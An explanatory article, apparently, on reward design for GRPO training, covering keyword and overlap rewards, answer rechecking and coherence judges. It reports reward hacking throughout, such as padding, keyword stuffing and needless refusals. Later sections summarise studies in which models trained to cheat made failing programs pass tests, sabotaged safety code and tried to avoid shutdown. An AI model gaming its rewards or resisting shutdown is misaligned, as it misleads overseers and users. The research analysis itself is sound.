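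*TinyV* describes a similar arrangement. Its rechecking model, also called TinyV, is a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that Xu and colleagues fine-tuned on examples of correct and incorrect rejections. It answers only "True" or "False", without reasoning first. This kept the extra training time to about 6%. Average accuracy rose from 51.8% to 54.5% for one of the two policies they trained, and from 57.2% to 60.0% for the other.

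Much of that gain comes from one of the four benchmarks, a set of 250 questions that Xu and colleagues assembled because rule-based checkers misjudge their answers. Scores on it rose by 10.0 and 6.4 points. On the other three, the average gain was 0.2 points for the general-purpose model and 1.6 for the one specialised in mathematics, and each model did slightly worse on one of the three. These three benchmarks may understate the benefit, because Xu and colleagues marked them with Prime Verifier, which still rejects correct answers in unfamiliar forms, and the baseline policy had trained on that checker's outputs. Gupta and Joshi are also concerned that the paper doesn't report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers.

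*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) also uses a small model to recheck answers that the rules reject. It uses the results to estimate how often the rules reject correct answers, and adjusts the weight update to compensate. According to Gupta and Joshi, this improved on the rules alone by 1.2 to 2.8 points, about as much as the other two designs did.

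Rechecking the answers that a keyword check rejects can fix wrong rejections but not wrong acceptances. A model asked to review answer A might well restore its reward. Answers B and C would never reach the model, because both contain "dangerous" and pass the keyword check.

### When the most accurate extractor is not the best reward

A checker that measures answers accurately might still train a policy badly. In a small test of this by the LessWrong experimenter, a format-only reward eliminated most of a model's accuracy. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, when accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.060. With a reward of 0.7 for a correct answer and 0.3 for the format, accuracy instead rose from 0.258 to 0.325, and format compliance rose from 0.390 to 0.838.

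The experimenter then compared three ways of extracting the answer to a grade-school mathematics problem. The lenient extractor accepted the correct number anywhere in the response, another took the last number, and the strict one read only what stood between two answer tags. To measure their accuracy, the experimenter had Claude Haiku 4.5 identify the final answer in each of 500 responses. Each extractor then served as the reward in a separate GRPO run, and Claude marked the trained model's answers to 50 new questions:

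| Extractor | Precision | Recall | Correct after training, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 70% | 96% | 23 |
| Last number | 96% | 91% | 16 |
| Strict tags | 96% | 31% | 24 |
| (No training) | – | – | 23 |

The last-number extractor was the most accurate overall, yet the model trained on it scored worst when each model always chose its most probable next token. All three trained models beat the untrained model when tokens were sampled at random, as in training, and answers were graded with the last-number extractor: the lenient reward gave 34.3%, the last-number reward 32.5% and the strict reward 28.2%.

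This experiment is too small to show that accurate extraction makes a worse reward. The model had only half a billion parameters, it trained on 100 problems, and the experimenter ran each version once. A difference of seven questions out of 50 could easily be due to chance.

The run with strict tags is easier to explain. Its reward rose from 0.100 to 0.270 mainly because the model learned to add the tags. The share of responses with proper tags rose from 0.417 to 0.890, while accuracy measured by the last number in each response rose only from 0.265 to 0.282. Before training, the extractor missed most correct answers because they lacked tags.

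## What models learn when a reward counts words

Free text has no short final answer to check, so developers often base the reward on whether a response contains certain words, or on what share of a reference answer's words it repeats.

### Why extra words pay

The check for "dangerous" gives a reward of 1 however often the word appears. Suppose the developer wants a finer signal and gives one point each for "dangerous", "risk" and "avoid". Answer B, the string of warning words, now scores 3. C ("not dangerous") and D (a correct warning) score 1, and A, the other correct warning, scores 0. The mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 1.09, so B gets an advantage of +1.61 and the other three get negative advantages. Training now reinforces only B, which makes no statement, whereas the original check also reinforced D.

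Rewards based on a reference answer often use token recall, the share of the reference's tokens that appear in the response. The response's length isn't part of the formula, so an extra word can raise the score but never lower it. Suppose a policy's first guess at a film's release year is right 40% of the time, its second guess 30% and its third 20%. Naming only the first guess earns 0.4 on average, and naming all three earns 0.9.

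### From padding to lists

Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025) saw this happen in *MASKSEARCH*, where they trained models to use a search engine to fill in words missing from Wikipedia passages. Half of the reward was for the format and half for the answer. They tried three versions of the answer reward on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the DAPO algorithm.

The first version was token recall. The policy added irrelevant material to its answers, which became much longer. The second version subtracted a length penalty from the recall:

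0.2 × min(max(log₂(n / 8k), 0), 4)

Here n is the length of the answer and k the length of the reference. An answer can be up to eight times as long as the reference without penalty. Each further doubling adds 0.2 to the penalty, up to a maximum of 0.8. If the correct answer is two tokens long, the policy can write 16 tokens without penalty, enough for eight guesses of that length. Answers became much shorter, but Wu and colleagues observed that the policy now listed candidate answers within the limit.

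In the third version, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model returned 1 if the answer agreed with the reference and 0 if it did not. This policy scored 34.71 and 19.48 points higher than the policies trained on the two recall-based rewards. Those margins probably overstate the advantage of the judge-based reward, because the same Qwen model also graded the final answers. However, the padding and the lists are visible in the answers regardless of which model grades them.

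Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran into the same incentive with GRPO in *AffectGPT-RL*. Their model names the emotions of a person in a video, with no fixed list of labels. The scoring formula uses emotion wheels, charts that group similar emotions, so "happy" can match "joyful". The formula ignores synonyms within an answer, so a redundant word doesn't lower the score, and a word for a different emotion might match. The policy produced long lists of emotion words.

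Lian and colleagues multiplied the score by a penalty whenever the model gave more words (n) than the reference (k). They tested three formulas:

- P₁ = 1 / (n − k + 1)
- P₂ = k / n
- P₃ = log k / log n

For a reference with three emotions, the penalties work out as follows. The last column gives the trained model's test score.

| Penalty | Share of reward kept with 6 words | With 12 words | Test score |
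|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 68.39 |
| P₃ | 61% | 44% | 68.05 |
| P₂ | 50% | 25% | 67.79 |
| P₁ | 25% | 10% | 67.60 |

All three penalties stopped the overlong answers, with a loss of less than one point. Lian and colleagues advise against P₁ because the reward deteriorated during training. P₃ is the mildest in this example, but when the reference contains only one emotion, a second word reduces the reward to zero because the logarithm of 1 is 0.

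The model without a penalty scores highest on the test because the test uses the same kind of formula as the reward. A developer who looked only at that column would choose this model, even though it pads its answers.

### Refusal phrases and borrowed vocabulary

A reward can also use keywords to classify a response as an answer or a refusal. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. Their simplest reward detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and "unable to". A model earned 3 points for refusing a risky question and lost 3 for answering it. It earned 1.5 points for answering a harmless question and lost 1.5 for refusing it. The reward also subtracted 0.01 points per word, but it did not depend on what an answer said about the image.

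A large vision-language model then judged the trained policies' responses. It counted a response as hacking if, for example, the response refused needlessly, ignored the question or was reduced to a stock phrase. With a 2-billion-parameter policy, 42.6% of responses counted as hacking. The average response was 0.98 points worse on a scale from 0 to 10 than before reinforcement learning.

Yao and colleagues blame the larger reward for refusing, but that explanation is incomplete for GRPO. On a harmless question, answers still score higher than refusals, and most of the difference between a 3-point and a 1.5-point reward cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The per-word penalty may matter more than it seems. If all eight responses in a group answer the question, their rewards differ mainly because of length, and the same division magnifies those small differences, so training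 favours the shortest answer even if it is generic.

The reward directly favoured refusal on borderline questions, where a refusal earned 2 points and an answer only 0.5. When Yao and colleagues added such questions to training and testing, the hacking rate rose to 48.1%.

The second reward added a vocabulary term, 3 × √c, where c is the share of a reference response's words that appear in the policy's response. The hacking rate at 2 billion parameters fell from 42.6% to 25.5%, and average quality rose by 0.21 points over the starting model instead of falling. These improvements can't all be attributed to the vocabulary term, because this version also reduced the rewards for refusing.

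The third reward counted a second set of words. For each image, a language model had listed about 19 visible objects, people and other details, and the policy earned more for mentioning them. It also lost points for words found in neither the list nor the reference. Hacking increased at every model size:

| Parameters | Refusal phrases only | With reference vocabulary | With image details as well |
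|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

The test set had only 320 questions, so the increase at 2 billion parameters amounts to about seven responses. But there was an increase at four model sizes, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

The formula rewards superficial mentions. Because of another square root, naming one detail out of 19 earns about 0.17 points, and naming four earns only twice as much. The penalty for unsupported words depends on their share of the response, so adding words from the list reduces it. A stock refusal followed by "The image contains knives" earns the bonus without engaging with the question.

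Yao and colleagues conclude that visual evidence helps only when a reliable verifier checks it. In support, they report that a judge-based check of visual evidence lowered hacking from 10.0% to 8.5%. But that experiment used questions about charts instead of safety questions, so the task changed along with the verifier.

### Formulas for length and readability

*A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, a blog post, describes a reward based only on a response's length in characters. The experimenter wanted a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to write 20-character summaries of Reddit posts. The reward was minus the difference between 20 and the response's length, so a perfect score was 0.

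Within the first 1% of a pass through the data, the policy was filling every response with random numbers up to the 256-token limit. All eight responses in each group then had the same length, so the reward signal vanished, and the drift penalty alone didn't restore the summaries.

This is better described as a collapse than as reward hacking, the post's term, because the policy didn't achieve a high reward. A 256-character response scores −236, while a blank one would score −20. The collapse happened in one run with a small model and a very weak drift penalty. The experimenter suggests a larger model, a stronger penalty, a lower token limit or a judge that penalises incoherent text.

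In *Auto-Weighted Group Relative Preference Optimization for Multi-Objective Text Generation Tasks*, Ichihara and Jinnai (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to translate English into simple Japanese, with one reward for fidelity to a reference translation and another from a readability formula. The formula is meant for Japanese text, and its score jumps when the text contains other characters. In one example, the policy translated the sentence and then added a version in Latin letters, which raised the readability score to a perfect 1.0. Over three runs, average readability rose from 0.70 to 0.86 while fidelity fell from 0.66 to 0.63.

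### Constraints that a program can check

Sometimes users ask for a particular word in the response. If a user asks for text that includes a product name and has no more than 30 characters, a program can check both exactly. IFEval, a benchmark that Google researchers released in 2023, contains 25 types of such instruction, including required keywords, minimum word counts and bans on commas. A developer can use the same checks as a reward.

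A policy can learn to pass the specific checks it is trained on without learning to follow instructions more generally. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin et al., 2025) argues that many models had overfitted to a small set of constraints like those in IFEval, and introduces IFBench, which tests for this with 58 new constraints. Reinforcement learning on a wider variety of constraints improved performance on unfamiliar ones. But it could also make models prioritize the constraint over the rest of the request, so that a response passed the check but answered the user less well. For example, a story that uses "lighthouse" exactly five times, as required, passes a keyword check even if the story makes no sense.

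Constraints can also conflict. Ichihara and Jinnai trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write five versions of Japanese advertising copy per prompt, rewarding similarity to a professional's text and diversity among the versions. Under ordinary GRPO with only these rewards, the model never produced all five versions for any of the 500 test prompts. They attribute this to the diversity score, which averaged over however many versions there were. After they added programs that checked length, brackets and repeated symbols, the model always produced five versions, and only 50 of the 2,500 texts broke the length rule.

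They then added a check for required keywords. The trained model included 96.9% of them, but length violations rose from 50 to 75. With their own variant of GRPO, which adjusts the reward weights during training, violations rose from 34 to 72. The texts also became less varied. Ichihara and Jinnai suspect that some keywords are long, which makes the two constraints hard to satisfy together.

### Rewarding overlap with a whole answer

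BLEU, a formula from machine translation, also counts words, but it is much harder to satisfy with a list. It measures what share of the response's single words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, also occur in a reference text. If p₁ to p₄ are those shares, then

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

B is the brevity penalty. It is 1 if the response is longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the response. A repeated word counts at most as many times as it appears in the reference.

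Suppose the reference for the sleeping-tablet question is "No. It is dangerous: together they can stop your breathing." Ignoring punctuation and capitals, the first two shares are:

| Response | Single words | Two-word runs |
|---|---|---|
| A: "No. Together they can stop your breathing." | 7 of 7 | 5 of 6 |
| B: "Dangerous dangerous risk avoid." | 1 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| C: "This is not dangerous; a glass or two is fine." | 2 of 10 | 0 of 9 |
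| D: "This is dangerous, as both slow your breathing." | 4 of 8 | 2 of 7 |
| E: "No. It is not dangerous: together they can't stop your breathing." | 9 of 11 | 6 of 10 |

With a full reference, both correct answers now beat B and C. The shares are calculated by dividing by the response's length, so padding lowers them, and matching the longer runs requires words in a sensible order. The reference also includes the effect on breathing, which a good answer needs and a list containing only "dangerous" leaves out. But the reward still isn't sensitive to meaning. A new response, E, means the opposite of the reference but uses nearly the same words, and it beats D on both measures.

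*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared BLEU scores with human preferences on nearly 900 pairs of chatbot answers, excluding ties. When BLEU used five reference answers from strong language models, the higher-scoring answer matched the human choice in 74.2% of pairs. A 27-billion-parameter reward model agreed with people 75.6% of the time according to the paper's introduction, and 77.6% according to its results section. At this sample size, each percentage is uncertain by about three points either way, so the comparison can't establish the size of the gap between BLEU and the reward model.

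These figures are less remarkable given that a rule that always chooses the longer answer agreed with people 65.1% of the time. The quality of the reference also mattered. A single reference from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave more than 72% agreement, but one from a half-billion-parameter model gave only 60.9%, less than the length rule. References much longer than the answers also worked less well.

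Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward in GRPO. They trained on 5,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, for which the untrained model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. The table shows the average over four benchmarks, with a language model as the judge:

| Training | Qwen, 7 billion | Qwen, 3 billion | Llama, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
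| Imitating the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward from an 8-billion-parameter reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Official chat version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

(The Llama model had some initial training on example answers before the experiment, because it was weak at following instructions.)

Training with BLEU as the reward worked nearly as well as training with the reward model for both Qwen models and slightly better for Llama, and BLEU takes far less time to compute. The random reward produced no comparable gain, so the improvement depended on what BLEU measured. In an automatic check of factual claims, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with BLEU also scored higher than the one trained with the reward model on two of three question sets and about the same on the third.

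The human evaluation is weaker evidence. Two of the researchers compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases and the other in 52.5%. These percentages count ties in BLEU's favour, so the second annotator may have preferred the policy trained with the reward model more often than the BLEU-trained one.

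The choice of prompts also made a large difference. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 45.3 when it trained on the prompts with the lowest initial BLEU scores, but only 33.4 when it trained on those with the highest, which was slightly worse than no training. When an answer already overlaps heavily with its reference, increasing the overlap may not improve its quality much.

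After training, the smaller Qwen model began 51.6% of its responses with "Certainly!", although fewer than 1% of the references contained the word. This habit didn't come from the reward. Chang and colleagues think GRPO amplified a tendency the model already had. A new verbal habit that appears during training is therefore not proof that the habit increases the reward.

### When overlap makes answers worse

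Li and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about word overlap. Their reward was ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that the response and the reference share in the same order, with gaps allowed. GPT-4's ratings of their 3-billion-parameter model fell slightly after training. Its ratings of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell much more, from 3.21 to 2.62 out of 5.

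The policy's answers averaged 182 words after training, compared with 194 before. ROUGE-L often accounts for precision as well as recall, which would explain why padding didn't increase the reward. The answers became more repetitive, with the share of repeated word pairs rising from 4.69% to 8.59%, and were often generic. When a prompt asked the policy to categorise several AI technologies, it defined each one without sorting them. The reward rose by only 0.05 during training, so the policy learned little from it.

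Li and colleagues' alternative, PrefBERT, also compares the response with a reference, but it learned to do this from 19,000 examples rated 1 to 5 for quality. It has 150 million parameters, far fewer than a typical judge. Four of the researchers rated answers to 150 prompts without seeing the models' names. They gave a 4 or 5 to 51.0% of answers from the model trained with PrefBERT, 41.7% from the one trained with ROUGE-L, and 37.8% from the untrained one. Unlike GPT-4, these raters found a small improvement from ROUGE-L.

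PrefBERT's reported overall average rating is 3.36, but its averages on the three datasets are 3.55, 3.6 and 3.5, and an overall average can't be lower than all of its parts. Its reported lead over ROUGE-L's 3.31 is therefore unreliable.

The starting models and references are more likely than the choice of formula to explain the difference between the two studies, since Chang and colleagues found that a mixture of BLEU and ROUGE also worked about as well as BLEU. Li and colleagues started from models already trained to follow instructions, and many of the references were Reddit answers or the output of an older OpenAI model. When they trained the 3-billion-parameter model to imitate those references directly, its rating fell from 3.59 to 2.59. Rewarding a policy for resembling a text that is worse than its own answer trains it to give worse answers.

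Chang and colleagues started from models with little or no such training, and even their best BLEU-trained models still performed worse than the developers' official chat versions. Their results support using BLEU to bring a raw model closer to good references, but don't show that it can improve a model that already writes better than its references.

Replacing word overlap with a learned score doesn't necessarily prevent padding, either. Li and colleagues also trained a policy with a general 3-billion-parameter reward model. The policy's answers grew to an average of 710 words. The human raters gave it 2.55 out of 5, well below the untrained model's 3.21, but GPT-4 gave it 3.99, the highest of any policy they trained.

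### How far the habit spreads

Cramming keywords into a summary does little harm by itself. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a model that learns such tricks also behaves worse elsewhere. They assembled more than a thousand responses that exploit a flawed grading method on small, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. In some of these tasks, the grading method rewards keywords, and the response is stuffed with them.

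They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and three other models on these examples. The models then exploited grading methods that were not in the training data and preferred graders who knew less about the subject. GPT-4.1 also sometimes gave dangerous advice and tried to avoid being shut down, though the examples involved neither. However, the models learned by imitating written examples, not through reinforcement learning. A dataset made up entirely of cheating may do more to teach a model that cheating is its role than an occasional undeserved reward would.

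Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) comes closer to real training. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat. It also became more likely to cooperate with malicious users, feign good behaviour and sabotage safety research code it was asked to work on. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting largely prevented these other behaviours, though the model still cheated.

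That study used deliberately chosen tasks and a model that had been taught the tricks. The model cheated by making failing programs appear to pass their tests, which is more plainly dishonest than repeating a reference's vocabulary. Neither study shows that a policy trained with GRPO to include "dangerous" in its answers would become harmful in other ways.

Cheating can also distort measurements of what a model can do. In June 2026, METR, which estimates the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimate depended on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated, and METR did not consider the figures robust. The result covers one model on METR's tasks and doesn't show which training rewards, if any, produced the cheating.

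## What a coherence score measures

Keyword checks and overlap formulas can't detect whether the sentences of a response form a coherent whole. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) compared 14 automatic measures of summary quality with expert ratings, and most of the measures agreed least with the experts on coherence. ROUGE-L's ranking of summarisation systems had a correlation of only 0.07 with the experts' ranking for coherence, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Developers who want to reward coherence therefore usually have a judge score it.

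### Coherence, fluency, relevance and truth

Linguists distinguish coherence from cohesion. Cohesion consists of visible links between sentences, such as pronouns, repeated words and connectives like "because". A text is coherent if a reader can relate its statements to one another and to a common point. The passage "Alcohol slows your breathing. Breathing exercises help singers. Many singers drink tea" is cohesive because consecutive sentences share a word, but it isn't coherent. Answer A ("No. Together they can stop your breathing.") is coherent without a "because", since the reader infers that the second sentence explains the first.

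Summarisation researchers use a similar definition. Fabbri and colleagues took theirs from the Document Understanding Conference, a series of summarisation contests. A coherent summary is well organised and builds from sentence to sentence, instead of being "a heap of related information". Their raters scored three other qualities separately:

- Fluency is the quality of the individual sentences, including their grammar and formatting.
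- Relevance is whether the summary includes the important content and leaves out the rest.
- Consistency is whether the source article supports every statement in the summary.

Consistency is the closest of these to truth, although a summary that repeats an article's mistake is still consistent.

Three experts and five crowd workers rated summaries of 100 news articles by 16 systems, on a scale from 1 to 5. The experts' averages show that a system can do well on one quality and badly on another:

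| Source of the summary | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 4.16 | 4.98 | 4.94 | 4.14 |
| NEUSUM (copies sentences) | 3.22 | 4.98 | 4.90 | 3.82 |
| RNES (copies sentences) | 3.71 | 4.97 | 4.81 | 4.06 |
| GPT-2, not trained to summarise | 3.63 | 3.40 | 3.97 | 3.30 |
| BART (writes its own sentences) | 4.18 | 4.94 | 4.90 | 4.25 |
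| Reference summary from the dataset | 3.26 | 4.47 | 4.79 | 3.77 |

NEUSUM copies whole sentences from the article, so its summaries are fluent and almost never contradict the source. But sentences from different parts of an article may not connect. The experts found NEUSUM's summaries less coherent than GPT-2's, even though GPT-2's were much less faithful to the article. The reference summaries scored poorly partly because the dataset's makers joined separate bullet points.

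RNES is an early example of using coherence as a reward. Its developers trained it in 2018 with reinforcement learning, using a reward that combined ROUGE with a model's score for how well sentences follow one another. Its summaries were more coherent than NEUSUM's, though the two systems also differ in other ways. Taking the first three sentences of the article worked better than either system.

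### How far people agree about coherence

Researchers usually measure a judge's accuracy against human ratings, which are themselves uncertain. The experts in Fabbri and colleagues' study initially reached an agreement score of only 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement rose to 0.71 after they reconsidered scores that differed from another expert's by more than two points. They could see one another's scores while doing this, so some of the increase may be due to conformity. They still disagreed most about coherence and relevance.

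The crowd workers' average ratings had almost no correlation with the experts'. The crowd workers tended to give a summary similar scores on all four criteria, as if they were rating their overall impression of it. For example, one factually correct summary included the phrase "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency, while the crowd workers gave it 2.8 and 3.2. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summaries in many languages, kept only coherence and consistency because its annotators had struggled to tell the four criteria apart. In earlier trials with all four, agreement between annotators had been close to zero.

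### Asking a judge for a number

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known design for a coherence judge. Its prompt describes the task, gives SummEval's definition of coherence almost word for word, and lists evaluation steps that the judge generated beforehand. It then gives the article, the summary, and a form with a blank for a score from 1 to 5.

Judges usually answer with a whole number, even when the prompt asks for decimals, and one number often dominates. Many summaries therefore tie. G-Eval breaks the ties by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each:

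score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

Suppose the judge gives one response a 60% chance of a 4, 30% of a 5 and 10% of a 3. Its weighted score is 4.2. A second response with a 60% chance of a 4, 10% of a 5 and 30% of a 3 has a weighted score of 3.8. A judge that output only the most likely score would give both a 4. GPT-4 didn't output these probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues sampled 20 scores per summary and estimated the probabilities from how often each score appeared.

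They compared the results with SummEval's expert ratings of coherence, using Spearman's correlation, which measures how similar two rankings are:

| Scorer | Correlation with experts on coherence |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.13 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5, single score | 0.36 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5, weighted score | 0.44 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4, single score | 0.56 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4, weighted score | 0.58 |
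| UniEval, a smaller model trained for evaluation | 0.58 |

GPT-4 was far better than word overlap but no better on coherence than the much smaller UniEval. The weighting helped GPT-3.5 considerably and GPT-4 only slightly. Weighted GPT-4 scored 0.457 on a second measure, Kendall's tau. Without ties, that score would mean GPT-4 put about 73% of pairs in the same order as the experts.

Some small open models are now about as accurate as the original G-Eval at judging coherence, so a developer can run a comparable judge on modest hardware. *SLMJury* (2026) reports a correlation with the same kind of human ratings of 0.62 for Phi-4 and 0.60 for Qwen3-14B. The correlation is lower for smaller models, at 0.47 for Qwen3-4B and 0.41 for Phi-4-mini.

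These correlations may overstate how well a judge would rank the responses in a GRPO group. SummEval includes both weak and strong systems, whose average coherence ranges from 2.28 to 4.18, and large differences are easier to rank. The responses in a group all come from one policy, so they may differ less. *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) calculated GPT-4's agreement with people separately for each system's summaries, and on coherence it was 0.43 for one of the older systems. The prompt was different from G-Eval's, so the narrower range may not fully explain the gap between the two results.

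### Do judges measure coherence in particular?

Some coherence prompts also cover other qualities. G-Eval's evaluation steps include checking that the summary covers the article's main topic and key points, which is relevance by SummEval's definition. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) defines coherence as whether the sentences "fit together and sound natural", and a judge could easily read "sound natural" as fluency. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of LLM-based Evaluations under Perturbations* (2024), the prompts for the four SummEval criteria are nearly identical apart from the criterion's name and a short definition, so the judge has only those few words to identify which quality to rate.

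Judges can also mix up criteria that the prompt defines clearly. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, sorted 11 common aspects of text quality into a hierarchy with clear definitions and devised 18 ways to damage a text, each aimed at a particular aspect. Shuffling the sentences of a summary, for instance, should lower its score for coherence but not for grammar. They found the language models confused the criteria, which made the scores less reliable. The 2023 study of GPT-4 found a similar problem in the judges' written explanations, where both ChatGPT and GPT-4 took off marks for faults unrelated to the criterion they were scoring.

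A dataset from *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that errors of fact or arithmetic can lower a coherence score. The researchers took 2,989 correct solutions to school mathematics problems and had a language model write about 18,800 flawed versions. They told the model to make each version internally coherent but mathematically wrong, and to carry the error through the later calculations. A judge that knew the right answer then scored every solution on five criteria. More than half of all the solutions scored below 4 out of 10 for whether their steps were logically connected and internally consistent.

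Some of those low marks were fair, because about 30% of the flawed versions contained unsupported jumps or empty filler, which break the connection between steps. Unless the model often failed to keep the other flawed versions coherent, the judge was also lowering coherence scores for wrong answers.

Coherence and consistency scores can fall together even when raters aren't confusing the two qualities. One summary in SummEval had ambiguous pronouns and factual errors, and the experts marked it down for both coherence and consistency. An unclear "he" can make a text harder to follow and also attach a statement to the wrong person.

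### Why a perfect coherence judge rewards answer C

Answer C ("This is not dangerous; a glass or two is fine.") is coherent because its second half follows from its first, but it is false. A perfect coherence judge would not lower the score for that, since the definition of coherence doesn't include truth.

Suppose such a judge gives 9 out of 10 to A, C and D, and 1 to B, the string of warning words. The mean is 7 and the standard deviation is 3.46, so B gets an advantage of −1.73 and the other three get +0.58 each. GRPO therefore reinforces C, which could kill someone, as much as A and D, the two correct warnings. The coherence score corrects the keyword check's mistakes on A and B, but neither reward penalizes C.

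A judge that lowers coherence scores for false claims might mark C down, which would make the score a less accurate measure of coherence but a better reward. A developer can't count on this, because the prompt doesn't tell the judge to check truth or how much weight to give it. C would probably lose points if the judge had information about the drug interaction and happened to use it in scoring, but a false claim about a less familiar drug might lose none. A developer who wants the reward to depend on truth has to ask for that separately.

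### When nearly every response scores near the top

Incoherence was common in summaries from 2017 to 2019, but current language models rarely produce it in short answers, so a judge asked only about coherence will give most responses a high score. This is called saturation, and it can make even accurate scores useless for ranking. In the 2023 study of GPT-4, the judge gave full marks for consistency to all 100 summaries from one system. The researchers called this overly generous, but SummEval's experts had given the same system an average of 4.96 out of 5. GPT-4's scores were nearly right, but they didn't show which of the 100 summaries was best.

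In an experiment by Han and colleagues, a judge's scores saturated during training. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write plans for programming tasks, and a second, frozen model turned the plans into code. In one version of the experiment, another 7-billion-parameter Qwen model judged the plans on five criteria, including the coherence of the steps. It gave the maximum overall score to 573 of 600 logged plans, and the average was 0.99 out of 1.

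They also proved what happens in the extreme case. Half of their reward was 1 if the code passed its tests and 0 if it failed. The other half was the judge's score multiplied by the plan's uplift, meaning how much it raised the frozen model's success rate. Let q be the success rate with the plan and q₀ the success rate without any plan. If the judge gives every plan in a group the same score, c, then a plan's expected reward is

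0.5q + 0.5c(q − q₀) = 0.5(1 + c)q − 0.5cq₀

The last term and the multiplier in front of q are the same for every plan in the group, so the reward ranks the plans by q alone, as it would with no judge.

The same is true when a developer adds a coherence score to a keyword check. Suppose a group contains only A, C and D, and the judge gives each a 9. The keyword check for "dangerous" adds 0 for A and 1 for each of the others, so the totals are 9, 10 and 10. The advantages are −1.41, +0.71 and +0.71, the same as with the keyword check alone, so training still discourages A even though it is a correct warning.

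Han and colleagues conclude that a nearly constant judge score has approximately the same effect as a constant one. That holds only when the other part of the reward separates the responses. If the judge's score were the only reward, and each response independently had a 95.5% chance of the maximum, the rate in their logs, about 69% of groups of eight would give no signal. Another 26% would contain exactly one response below the maximum, and that response would have an advantage of −2.65 however small the deduction. The policy would therefore have little to learn from except the judge's occasional deductions.

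A finer scale can recover some differences. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) compared a judge's scores with its choices when it saw two responses side by side. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge and a 5-point scale, the scores and choices conflicted in 23.3% of pairs, including pairs where the scores tied but the direct comparison had a winner. A finer scale combined with probability-weighted scores reduced the conflicts to 14.9%. However, Wang and colleagues had balanced their test data so that every score was equally common, whereas a GRPO group may contain eight answers that all deserve a 9.

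They also point out a flaw in G-Eval's weighting. The judge gives some probability to words that aren't scores, so the weights may not add up to 1. If 10% goes to such words and the rest to a 5, the response gets 4.5 instead of 5. In a saturated group, such a difference could decide which response GRPO reinforces. Wang and colleagues avoid this flaw by normalising the probabilities over the permitted scores.

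### Filtering broken text and maximising coherence

A coarse coherence score may be good enough for removing broken text. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and found that some then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Fine-tuning can also damage a model's ability to answer sensibly, so they needed to distinguish harmful answers from incoherent ones. They had GPT-4o rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and, separately, for coherence. They discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment.

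For this purpose, the judge doesn't need to distinguish an answer that deserves 80 from one that deserves 95, because both pass. Saturation is also harmless, since a filter is supposed to let most sensible answers through, and no model was training to raise the score. Confusion between criteria could still distort the result. If a judge lowered its coherence scores for hateful content, the filter would remove some of the answers the experiment was meant to count.

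A filter also depends on the absolute value of the score, which ordinary GRPO ignores. In *SLMJury*, Phi-4-mini's ranking of summaries by coherence had a correlation of 0.41 with human rankings, but its Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two raters give the same score beyond chance, was only 0.02. Such a judge might rank some responses usefully but still put them on the wrong side of a fixed cut-off. A developer who uses coherence as a filter, or as a gate inside a combined reward, needs to check the cut-off against examples scored by that judge.

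A coherence score used as a training reward has to separate good responses from slightly better ones. Li and colleagues developed PrefBERT because they found that overlap measures such as ROUGE gave similar scores to clearly better and clearly worse responses, whereas GRPO needs distinct rewards for them.

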